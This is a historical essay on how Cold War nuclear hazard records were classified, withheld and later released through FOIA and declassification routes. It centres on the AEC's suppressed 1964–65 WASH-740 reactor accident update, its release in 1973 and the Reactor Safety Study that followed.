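# Declassification as Late Review of Cold War Hazards

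## How hazard information was kept secret and how it becomes public

Declassification is the formal lifting of legal secrecy from government information. During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and other governments kept secret much evidence about the dangers of their own nuclear programmes, including studies of reactor accidents, records of radiation experiments on people, and measurements of fallout from bomb tests. Outside experts and the people exposed often learned of it only 8 to 70 years later. A late review is an examination of a hazard by people outside the responsible programme, years after the decisions that created it. Declassified papers supply much of the material for these reviews, but some comes from papers that officials withheld even though no secrecy law covered them.

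### One agency with three duties

In the United States, most of these papers originated at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress created the AEC in 1946, and in January 1947 it took over the work of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. Its main tasks were producing fissionable material and developing and testing weapons. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to continue making weapons, promote a private nuclear power industry, and protect the public from that industry's radiation.

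These duties conflicted from the start. The AEC wanted safety rules that would protect public health without frightening off the utilities, which were already cautious about an expensive and unproven technology. In 1956 two members of Congress, impatient with the pace, introduced a bill requiring the AEC to build six power plants itself. The House narrowly rejected the bill, but it left the AEC under pressure to show results as it set up its regulatory programme.

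The resulting rules bound private licensees but not necessarily the AEC, whose weapons plants the 1954 act exempted from licensing. The agency said it intended to run its own reactors safely, but kept the right to depart from its standards when "overriding national security considerations dictate." Its director of regulation could offer advice about AEC-owned reactors but had no authority over them. At Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State that General Electric ran under contract, the agency that wanted the plutonium therefore also made the final decisions about safety. Contractors did nearly all the AEC's work. In 1952 they had about 135,000 employees and the AEC had about 6,700, so much of the paperwork started out in company and university offices.

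Congress gave oversight of the AEC to a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, so worried outsiders had nowhere else in Congress to go. The AEC had to keep the committee's nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed", which gave them a view of the programme that few other outsiders had. But they wanted nuclear power at least as much as the AEC did, and often complained that licensing procedures were holding the industry back. Walker calls the relationship a kind of symbiosis. After the mid-1960s, critics of nuclear power began to complain that the committee's oversight wasn't careful enough, which drew the committee and the agency closer together in defence of their common interests.

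The AEC ceased to exist in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of power reactors. The weapons work and most of the old records went first to a short-lived successor agency and then to the Department of Energy (DOE).

### Radiation dose and iodine-131

The hazard in most of these papers is ionising radiation, which damages living cells. Radiation dose is the energy absorbed by the body, measured in grays, or joules per kilogram of tissue. The sievert adjusts the dose for the harm that different kinds of radiation do. American documents of the period use the rad, a hundredth of a gray, and the rem, a hundredth of a sievert. Natural sources give most people two or three thousandths of a sievert a year. Physicians had long known that high doses cause skin damage, sterility and cancer. They were much less sure about the effects of low doses, which remained a question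 for specialists until fallout alarmed the public in the mid-1950s.

Reactors and nuclear explosions both produce iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine. It settles on pasture, passes through cows into milk, and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk. Children tend to get the highest doses, because their thyroids are small and they drink a lot of milk. Half of any amount decays in eight days, so after 80 days about a thousandth remains. Nobody can measure it decades later, so anyone estimating the dose a child in a given county received has to work from records made at the time, such as discharge logs, weather records and milk sample results.

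### Classified papers, Restricted Data and informal withholding

Officials kept such papers from the public in several ways, and a person asking for them today needs to know which one applies.

Ordinary classification rests on the president's authority. An authorised official judges that disclosure could damage national security and marks the document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether the expected harm is "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set the rules that still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from the National Archives. Under the order, officials may not classify anything to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, or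 to spare an agency embarrassment. The AEC's early rules were looser. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994, found that the agency kept some information secret because it feared bad publicity and legal claims.

Restricted Data has a different legal basis. Congress defined it in the Atomic Energy Act as, roughly, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has expressly removed from the category. A calculation about a bomb is secret by law from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it, and it stays secret until officials decide otherwise. In 1995, a National Academies committee reviewed the DOE's secrecy rules and recommended that the department forbid abuses of this kind of classification,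 as the president's orders already did for ordinary classification.

The same committee described two related categories with confusing names. Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of atomic weapons, is still classified despite its name. Congress created the other category, unclassified controlled nuclear information, in 1981 to keep information such as the floor plans of nuclear facilities from terrorists. The DOE may withhold this information even though it is not classified, and the committee found that the department had expanded the category well beyond its original purpose without any update to the law.

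Officials also withheld some papers that were not classified. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general sent its School of Aviation Medicine a panel's conclusions about whole-body radiation, with a note that the information was not classified but "should not be given general publicity." In May 1955 the AEC's medical advisers reported to its chairman that less than 5 percent of the medical programme was classified. Two months earlier George LeRoy, a medical school dean who advised the AEC on bomb-test research, had told a Senate subcommittee that a considerable amount of information had not reached doctors and scientists "for one reason or another". The Advisory Committee put these two statements side by side in its notes. LeRoy may have been thinking of classified weapons tests, but the statements are easy to reconcile if much of the withholding was informal.

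The way a paper was withheld makes a large practical difference to a requester. Ordinary classified papers have a deadline for declassification and an appeals panel outside the agency, but Restricted Data has neither. An informally withheld paper needs no declassification, so it never appears on a declassification schedule, and a requester has to know or guess that it exists. The agency can also still refuse to release it on other grounds, such as that it contains a company's trade secret or is an internal draft.

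### Asking under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, is part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. With narrow exceptions for foreign governments, anyone can request records by describing them well enough for the agency to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It can usually take up to ten more in unusual circumstances, such as having to collect files from a distant site or consult another agency. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the same agency, who has 20 working days to decide the appeal.

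After that, the requester can sue in a federal district court. The judge considers the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency must justify its refusal. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without waiting for an answer, although the judge may allow the agency more time if it shows that circumstances are exceptional and that it is working diligently.

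The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for old nuclear papers. Exemption 1 covers information that is properly classified under an executive order, so a judge can check whether the classification was proper. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and agencies use it for Restricted Data. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a reactor manufacturer's design data. Exemption 5 protects internal memoranda, including drafts and advice that preceded a decision, but agencies can't use it to withhold such deliberations once the records are 25 years old. Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any parts of the document it can reasonably separate out. It may withhold the rest only if it foresees actual harm from disclosure or another law forbids disclosure. For classified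 subjects, the agency may also refuse to say whether a record exists.

In practice, requests mostly stall in the queue. The Department of Justice (2026), in its *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary*, counted a record 1,707,197 requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and a record backlog of 339,671, up 27 percent in a year. Simple requests took about 49 days on average. These figures may be a poor guide to requests for Cold War hazard records, because the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60 percent of all requests and exemption 1 made up only 0.21 percent of the exemptions agencies cited. A request for a 1960s reactor file is unusual and probably takes longer than average.

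The number of full-time staff handling FOIA requests at 25 large agencies also fell 16 percent in a single year, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Shaw's *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* (2026) described bounced emails and broken portals as the new normal. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates such requests for news outlets, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* that many reporters now use the law only for projects with deadlines as long as a book's. In August 2025 the DOE, which holds most of the AEC's papers, sought to close requests made before October 2024 unless the requesters wrote in to say they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's news roundup *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

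### Declassification on request and by the calendar

A person who knows of a particular classified document can ask for a mandatory declassification review instead. The agency must carry out the review, but it may still decide to release nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) lists US citizens, permanent residents and US organisations as eligible to ask. The agency that created the classified information decides first. It can decline to review anything it has already reviewed in the past two years, and it need not search certain intelligence files.

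A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. The panel can overrule the agency, but it has no power over Restricted Data. It has also been very slow. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that most appeals took many years and that the panel did not take them in order of arrival, so appellants had little idea when to expect a decision. On 17 August 2026 the director of ISOO signed *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026), a notice of reforms that also covers the remand of cases. It is too early to know how much the reforms will shorten the wait.

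Under Obama's order, classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the year they turn 25, without a request and whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt information in nine categories, including anything that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Most exempted records are declassified at 50 years, though key weapon design concepts and the names of human sources can stay secret longer.

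Restricted Data falls outside this timetable because a president's order cannot override an act of Congress. This exclusion affects many records besides bomb designs. For example, a memorandum about releases from a plutonium plant may contain a paragraph on production methods, which someone has to find and remove before the rest can be made public.

President Clinton ordered the first version of the programme in 1995. According to David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, later orders pushed back the deadlines and added new grounds for exemption, so relatively few high-level records came out. Files also get stuck between agencies. If a State Department paper quotes the CIA, the CIA must review it too. An agency that doesn't answer such a referral in time, normally within one year, is supposed to lose its claim. Yet in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published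 by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper still describes an endless loop of referrals that holds up releases for decades.

### Release by the department and by official inquiry

The DOE can also declassify its own files. The secretary of energy starts the process and can complete it alone for many kinds of Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act gives the department independent authority. Releasing information about the military use of weapons also requires the Defense Department's agreement. The National Academies committee saw the DOE's independence as an opportunity, but it also calculated how long the backlog would take to review. The DOE estimated that it held some 280 million classified pages, a figure the committee considered very uncertain. Reading them by the usual methods would take almost 9,000 person-years, at about 31,000 pages per reviewer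 per year, and the department was creating new classified documents faster than it released old ones. Reviewers also had good reason to be cautious, because a mistaken release can't be undone, while keeping a paper secret unnecessarily rarely gets anyone into trouble.

The president or Congress starts an official inquiry. Its great advantage is that investigators with security clearances can read files while they are still secret and then press for the release of the important ones. The Advisory Committee worked this way. Its copies of two Pentagon committee transcripts, one Confidential from 1950 and one Secret from 1952, carry declassification stamps from 1994. The agencies or the president normally make the final decision on release. Either chamber's intelligence committee can also vote to disclose a secret, and if the president objects, the full chamber can settle the matter. But Congress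 usually asks the executive branch to release the information.

An inquiry's own records can also remain secret. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wanted its records released as fully as possible. Almost 25 years after the attacks, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on such releases, was still pressing for a review of two important sets of records, according to its *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026): a summary of the president's daily intelligence briefings and a collection of memoranda concerning senior officials.

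### What makes a review independent

At best, each of the five routes makes a document public, but none ensures that someone competent then examines the hazard. An independent review must meet four tests. The reviewer must see the evidence, including the parts that are still secret or that make the programme look bad, must not answer to the programme, and must be free to publish. The findings must also arrive while somebody can still change something, such as the site of a reactor or the schedule of a series of bomb tests.

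Release alone meets none of these tests. It makes some pages available, usually after the originating agency has selected and censored them, but nobody has to read them, and anyone who does may never see the rest of the file. There is still no reviewer whose independence could be judged and no finding to publish. The release date depends on queues and anniversaries, regardless of when the decision that the papers might have influenced was made.

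The AEC's own arrangements passed only some of these tests. Its regulatory staff saw the evidence on private reactors in good time, but answered to the same five commissioners who were promoting the industry. The Joint Committee was outside the agency and could also see much of the evidence, but it shared the agency's ambitions and could not publish classified material. Historians using declassified files are free of those ambitions and can publish what they find, but they see the evidence decades after the event. Even the WASH-740 update, the AEC's unfinished 1964–65 revision of its study of severe reactor accidents, took eight years to become public. Late review is almost by definition too late to affect the original decision, but it may still be in time for people who need medical care or compensation, and for plants that are still running.

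## The reactor accident study withheld in 1965 and released in 1973

In 1964 and 1965, a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an AEC research centre on Long Island, estimated the effects of the worst imaginable accident at a large nuclear power plant on the surrounding area. One estimate was 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the work, told a critic who asked for it that no new report existed, and released the papers only in 1973, after a lawyer threatened to sue. The work is known as the WASH-740 update because it was meant to revise the AEC's 1957 study, WASH-740.

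Two historians, Walker in his chapter *Dilemma over Disasters* and Wellock (2021) in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, have reconstructed the case from the agency's files. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also sponsored Walker's book, but both criticize the AEC. Neither mentions a secrecy marking on any of the papers. Officials apparently kept the papers from the public simply by not releasing them.

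### The 1957 study and the liability law

In the mid-1950s, private insurers would cover only a small part of the risk faced by companies that might build nuclear plants. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under the act, private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage from an accident and the government covered another $500 million. The companies owed victims nothing beyond that total of $560 million.

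While the bill was pending, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how bad an accident could be, and Brookhaven answered in WASH-740. The report described an accident in which a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment, the steel and concrete building around the reactor, failed. WASH-740 estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the likelihood at roughly one in a million a year for each reactor, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

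The study's frightening figures supported the bill by showing why no private insurer could carry the whole risk and why the government should step in. But they also raised the question of why anyone should build the plants, and they showed that the law would pay only $560 million of a $7 billion loss, or 8 percent.

### How the update began

The act was due to expire on 1 August 1967, and plants took years to build. In October 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light asked what would happen to a plant that had a construction permit by that date but no operating licence. The AEC's lawyers thought the law would cover it, and the agency proposed a short amendment to remove any doubt.

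The coal industry saw an opportunity. Coal producers, railroads, mining equipment makers and the miners' union had formed the National Coal Policy Conference in 1959, and by 1963 the group openly opposed federal support for nuclear power. In March 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from the coal districts of western Pennsylvania, introduced a rival amendment that would have covered only plants with an operating licence by the deadline. Saylor argued that if the plants were as safe as the AEC claimed, taxpayers had no reason to insure them.

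At a hearing on the AEC's amendment, Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked, almost in passing, whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study before it came back for an extension of the whole law. James Ramey, one of the five AEC commissioners, replied, "Yes, sir." The amendment passed quickly, and the AEC was committed to a new study.

Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired the steering committee, as he had for the original study. Kenneth Downes, a mechanical engineer, again led the work at Brookhaven, this time with ten scientists. In July 1964 the laboratory promised to try to finish in three months.

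The steering committee first met on 5 August. It wanted an objective report, but not one so gloomy that the public would reject nuclear power or so cheerful that it looked like a whitewash. Some members expected better results than in 1957, because engineers had seven more years of experience and had designed better safety equipment. But the plants had also grown, and a larger reactor holds more radioactive material that can escape. The 1957 team had assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. Jersey Central's Oyster Creek plant was to produce 515 megawatts of electricity, and Connecticut Yankee 550.

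### A thousand-megawatt reactor with a hole in its containment

Brookhaven's scientists made two early choices that shaped what followed. They declined to estimate how likely an accident was, because they lacked both the expertise and the data. They also assumed no benefit from the new safety equipment, because Downes understood the assignment as calculating the most pessimistic accident "that cannot be shown false", and nobody could prove that the equipment would always work.

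On 16 December 1964, Downes presented a model of an accident at a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The reactor core, which holds the uranium fuel, melts and drops to the bottom of its steel vessel, where the temperature passes 800 degrees Celsius within three hours. The safeguards fail, and there is a large hole in the containment. The hole did not require an explosion. The team imagined, for example, that radioactivity could escape through a containment door somebody had left open.

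With those assumptions, the accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. In figures that Brookhaven meant to publish separately, the team estimated that the accident would significantly contaminate 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres and cause $17 billion in damage. The estimate of up to 45,000 deaths, the most notorious figure in the affair, came up early in the work. Before the AEC's commissioners had heard about it, Brookhaven decided to leave all deaths and injuries out of its report because the numbers were so uncertain and were sure to cause an outcry.

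At the December meeting the Brookhaven experts also indicated that the worst consequences would be 40 to 100 times those of the 1957 study. It is unclear which consequences they meant, since the withheld estimate of deaths is about 13 times the 1957 figure and the estimate of damage is less than two and a half times the 1957 figure.

AEC staff who promoted reactor development looked for a way to soften these findings. Stanley Szawlewicz, who ran a research branch in their division, suggested studying only "reasonable" accidents, somewhat less severe than the worst. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory objected, on proper scientific grounds, that Brookhaven had ignored experiments showing that less radioactive material would escape from damaged fuel. Downes answered that he knew of no data that substantially reduced the potential consequences. David Okrent, who represented the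 AEC's independent safety advisers on the steering committee, complained that some colleagues secretly hoped another group would produce more optimistic probabilities.

By now the agency feared that if it published the worst case, the coal lobby and local opponents of reactors would use it. But if it let Brookhaven assume that the containment worked, the study would show hardly anyone outside the plant being harmed, which would leave little reason to renew the liability law. Its fear of opponents may have been exaggerated. Walker found that the people who had fought proposed reactors in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California had rarely mentioned the 1957 figures, which had been public all along.

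### What 1,500 reactor-years could prove

Beck hoped to show that an accident with such terrible consequences was very unlikely, so he hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability. Its analysts had records covering 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) at American plants of various types. They reported 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

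A short calculation gives the same result. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is *p* in each reactor-year. The chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is then (1 − *p*)^1500, which is very close to e^(−1500*p*). If *p* were 1 in 500, a clean record this long would have a chance of e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and a higher *p* would make it even less likely. Statisticians' shortcut for such cases is to divide three by the number of trouble-free trials, which here gives 3/1,500, or 1/500.

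The figure of 1 in 500 per reactor per year is an upper limit on the risk, though people easily mistake it for an estimate. Wellock applies it to an imagined fleet of 1,000 reactors and finds that two major accidents a year were possible. The multiplication is right, but the result means at most two a year. The same clean record would be 92 percent likely if the true risk were 1 in 17,000, and almost certain if it were one in a million, in which case the fleet would have one catastrophe every 1,000 years on average. The data were enough to rule out a disastrous technology but not to distinguish a fairly safe one from an extremely safe one.

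Planning Research's analysts believed the true risk was lower than the ceiling of 1 in 500, but they had too little data to show by how much. Lowering the ceiling to one in a million by the same method would have required three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of operation by the whole imagined fleet. Even the 1 in 500 ceiling depended on future reactors behaving like past ones, and only three commercial plants then running were larger than the small reactor in the 1957 study.

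Beck also had estimates he called "quasi-probabilities", which combined expert judgement, some failure data and diagrams of reactor systems. The estimated chance of an accident ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion per reactor-year. These figures were too low to believe, and the regulatory staff decided that they were useless. The AEC was left with a statistical upper limit that was too high to reassure anybody.

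### From two reports to a two-page letter

At the December meeting, Beck proposed splitting the work in two. A short summary for Congress would state in general terms that the consequences were worse than estimated in 1957. A technical volume with the numbers would follow some months later and would not mention liability. Beck insisted that both be public, but Congress could still have renewed the law before the numbers came out.

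Brookhaven finished its draft summary in late January 1965. The team wrote that it saw no reason to expect less damage than the 1957 study had estimated, and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater". Walker calls this so understated as to be misleading, which seems fair, since the team had already calculated damages of $17 billion.

Beck then showed the drafts to a reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association. He wanted to know whether Brookhaven had overlooked any data and how much detail to publish. Harold Vann, the committee's chairman, asked whether the findings meant that nobody should build more reactors. Downes said they meant instead that the public's protection depended completely on the safety equipment. Vann's committee wanted the AEC to send Congress a few bland phrases instead of a report. At a meeting of the American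 Nuclear Society in February, many delegates wanted the agency to abandon the study altogether.

Industry engineers were entitled to criticise the assumptions, and a good outside review would have included them. But they had a large stake in the answer, and they were the only outsiders the AEC consulted on the drafts. The AEC did not ask the state health departments, the insurers or the people who lived near proposed plants.

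The commissioners first heard of the trouble on 17 March 1965 and leaned towards Vann's idea of a brief letter. On 25 March one of them, John Palfrey, changed his mind and urged his colleagues to publish. Palfrey was a law professor who had helped to write an influential industry report in favour of government indemnity in 1956. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities, which made sense only if the safeguards were reliable, while asking Congress to go on protecting the companies in case the safeguards failed. In effect, it was willing to impose on large populations a risk that it treated as too large for manufacturers and utilities to bear. Palfrey thought that hiding the Brookhaven work would make the AEC look even worse.

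For some weeks the commission considered a "short form" made up of two letters and a "long form" containing both drafts, neither of which included Brookhaven's numbers. It eventually chose to send a letter shorter than either. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, showed Holifield a draft and, with his approval, sent the two-page letter to the Joint Committee on 18 June 1965. Seaborg wrote that major accidents were now even less likely than in 1957, that the consequences could be "substantially more" serious, and that both points strengthened the case for extending the law.

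Walker judges that the letter summarised the study's conclusions accurately, if delicately. Its summary was just about accurate on the consequences of an accident, but seems to me less so on the likelihood of one.

Beck's draft argued that better knowledge and equipment had made accidents less likely, but it also recorded hundreds of minor incidents in seven years, including cracks and corrosion that could have led to serious accidents. The only statistical estimate was the upper limit of 1 in 500. Seaborg's letter left out both the incidents and this estimate.

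The commission then tried to keep the drafts secret. When reporters for the trade journal *Nucleonics* got Brookhaven scientists to admit that the study existed, Ramey telephoned the editors and persuaded them not to print anything. Beck told the steering committee that the update had "not in fact, been completed", which was technically correct because nobody had combined the drafts into a final report.

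An unwritten agreement with the coal lobby, reached in the spring of 1965, had already made it easier to stay silent about the Brookhaven study. The AEC would stop attacking coal plants over air pollution, and the coal interests would stop attacking nuclear power over safety. Walker could not establish whether the AEC had the study in mind. At the June hearings on the liability law, the coal representatives mentioned the study once in passing and otherwise discussed only money and legal rights.

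### The replies to David Pesonen

Outsiders knew about the study because Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964. In August 1965 David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay reactor, wrote to Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey replied by sending him Seaborg's letter of 18 June. Pesonen wrote again, citing the speech and saying that the first reply had not really answered his request. On 8 October Palfrey conceded that the AEC had reviewed its earlier findings, but said that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

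Palfrey's statement was literally defensible, since the drafts were not a report, but it misled Pesonen about what the AEC held. Palfrey was also the commissioner who had argued for publication six months earlier. Pesonen did not believe him. In an article in *The Nation* on 18 October, he accused the agency of having abandoned or suppressed the update for the sake of public relations and the liability law. He was right, although he had not seen any of the update. When the article prompted inquiries, the AEC repeated what Palfrey had written.

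### Release under threat of a lawsuit

The AEC turned down further requests from opponents of nuclear power over the next few years. It also refused Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but a senator was harder to ignore, so it promised him an entirely new revision of WASH-740 instead. In early 1971 it gave part of that job to its regulatory staff, with a few people and a budget of about $200,000. The staff had dozens of licence applications to handle and made no progress on the revision.

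Myron Cherry, a Chicago lawyer who represented anti-nuclear groups, then threatened to sue for the 1965 papers, and the AEC's leaders concluded that they would have to release them. They seem to have done so on 25 June 1973, the date of an AEC press release that Walker cites for his account of the 45,000 deaths.

Cherry probably based his threat on the Freedom of Information Act, though Wellock does not name the legal basis. Pesonen could not have made such a threat in 1965 because the act was not yet in force. Cherry was also representing the consumer advocate Ralph Nader against the AEC in *Nader v. Ray* (1973), a separate case in the federal district court in Washington, and a party to a lawsuit can sometimes get documents from the other side. Because the AEC gave in, no judge decided whether it could have withheld the papers as internal drafts. Beck's insistence that they were unfinished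 would have supported that argument.

Large casualty estimates entered the public debate even though the study was withheld. In its report on the Nader suit, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of 20 Nuclear Power Plants*, the Environmental Law Reporter wrote that an uncontrolled loss of cooling water could conceivably kill and injure hundreds of thousands of people. That is well above Brookhaven's estimate of 45,000, but the two are not quite comparable because Brookhaven counted only deaths.

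Wellock writes that the update "was not secret", even though the AEC had not released it. This could mean that many people knew of the study, as Walker agrees, or that the papers were not classified, which also fits the record. Either way, Pesonen knew that the study existed and still could not get it.

Officials still described the study as unfinished after the AEC was abolished. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1985) told a Californian who asked for the update that it "was never completed", but that seven binders of preliminary calculations, letters and other records were available in its public reading room in Washington. In June 1980 the journalist Karl Grossman cited the Freedom of Information Act to request a single page from the collection, document 136, which he identified as a letter to Szawlewicz from the Battelle Memorial Institute (Grossman, 1980). By then the act was clearly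 in use for these papers, but it helped people find documents in a file that was already open.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The promise to Gravel grew into a much bigger project. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a study of both the probability and the consequences of reactor accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, eventually cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts.

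To address the problem that Planning Research could not solve, Rasmussen counted failures of parts instead of catastrophes. Nobody had seen a catastrophe at a power reactor, but pumps, valves and switches failed often enough to provide statistics. The method, fault tree analysis, came from Bell Labs' work for the American missile programme in 1962. The analyst starts with the event to be avoided, such as no emergency water reaching the core, and works backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both are needed, and adds them, as an approximation, if either is enough.

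The weak point is multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But if both draw power from a single cable that fails one time in 10,000, the real risk is about 100 times higher. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single fault a common-cause failure. Disagreement over such failures produced enormous gaps between estimates. General Electric put the chance of one dangerous sequence, in which a reactor fails to shut down after a routine disturbance, at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called nonsense. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

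The AEC's general manager wanted Rasmussen's study to bury WASH-740. Ramey, who remembered 1965, did not want Rasmussen to calculate consequences until the probabilities looked convincing, and said he would oppose the study if it showed even one death. Dixy Lee Ray, a biologist who had since joined the commission, replied that anybody could work out the consequences from the 1957 study.

Cherry's threat weakened Ramey's position, because a figure of 45,000 deaths was going to reach the newspapers whatever Rasmussen did. At the end of May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commission a rough estimate that a meltdown with serious health effects had a chance of about one in a million, and that a worst case with 1,400 early deaths would happen once in 10 billion years. Ramey gave way. The Reactor Safety Study had already been under way for more than a year, but the prospect of the release was one reason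 it covered consequences as well as probabilities. In September, after the old papers were released, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that the upper-limit calculations in WASH-740 were "far from reality".

Rasmussen had done little of the fault tree work when he gave those reassuring figures. The August 1974 draft put the overall chance of a serious core accident at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the one in a million that the AEC had long assumed. It found that the main dangers were small leaks, operator mistakes and common-cause failures, which posed a much greater risk than the sudden large pipe break that designers had prepared for.

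The AEC had withheld the drafts of 1965, but it sent this one out for comment on 20 August 1974. Its own regulatory staff set up a task force, which returned a report on the draft in December (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). The final version came out in October 1975, and critics attacked its incomplete data, its calculations and its limited peer review. They objected above all to the executive summary, which compared the very uncertain risks of reactors with well-measured ones such as plane crashes. Ramey had pushed for that comparison to win over the public. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study and disavowed the summary, an episode that the agency's own short history describes as a public humiliation.

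In March of that year, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began with minor faults. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, and the study's reputation recovered. One accident can't confirm a probability of 1 in 17,000, so it supported the team's ranking of the dangers much more than its probability estimates. Regulators began to use the study's method seriously, and it is now a standard part of reactor safety.

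### The withheld figures beside later ones

Brookhaven's death estimate has held up less well than its damage estimate. The most severe accident tabulated in the final Reactor Safety Study involved about 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion in property damage, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team counted later deaths from cancer separately. The damage figure is close to Brookhaven's $17 billion, at least before adjusting for ten years of inflation, and the main change was in the probability assigned to it.

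The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, published in 2012, modelled severe accidents at two working plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The study found that even if operators failed to stop the accident, it would develop slowly enough for people nearby to leave, and much less radioactive material would escape than older studies had assumed. It estimated the risk of early death from radiation to be essentially zero.

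This doesn't prove that Brookhaven miscalculated. Its team was asked for the worst accident that nobody could rule out, and assumed a large hole in the containment. The 2012 analysts followed particular chains of failure that they judged likely enough to matter. They also reported the risk to an individual and not a total number of deaths, so their results can't be compared directly with the figure of 45,000. Cottrell seems to have been right in 1964 that experiments on damaged fuel would lower the estimates. Publishing the study would have let Cottrell make that argument openly.

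### What engineers, Congress and the public lost

Walker argues that withholding the study did not deprive scientists and engineers of any vital insight. The study largely used the 1957 method with better computing. Its main result was that a big reactor can do more harm than a small one if everything fails, which was obvious.

The best evidence against this view comes from 1966, when reviewers of two large proposed plants realised that a melted core might burn through its vessel and then breach the containment. Until then, the AEC had relied on the containment to hold, whatever happened to the core. Okrent later called this a revolution in reactor safety. Brookhaven had described an accident with both a melted core and a breached containment two years earlier, and Downes had told the industry that everything depended on the safety equipment. But the reviewers identified how a melted core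 could cause the breach, which Brookhaven had only assumed. Okrent had also sat on Beck's steering committee, and the industry's safety experts had read the drafts. Walker is probably right on the narrow question of what specialists could have learned.

Congress lost more when the study was withheld. In August 1965 the Joint Committee unanimously recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act for ten years, and both chambers soon agreed. The law kept the total cover at $560 million, about 3 percent of the $17 billion that Brookhaven had estimated. Holifield had seen Seaborg's letter in draft, but nothing in Walker's account suggests that members voting on the bill knew the figure. A lawyer for the coal industry objected at the hearings that the act stopped victims from suing the companies for anything above the limit. The AEC answered that victims of a catastrophe could always ask Congress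 for more. With Brookhaven's estimate, someone could have asked where the other $16 billion would come from.

The missing probability mattered just as much. The coal lobby called the government's cover a massive subsidy because plant owners paid only a small fee for it. If any catastrophe would use up the government's whole $500 million, a fair annual premium for each reactor would be $1 million at the ceiling probability of 1 in 500, but $500 at one in a million. The AEC had paid for a report that showed how wide that range was, and nobody could judge the subsidy without knowing this.

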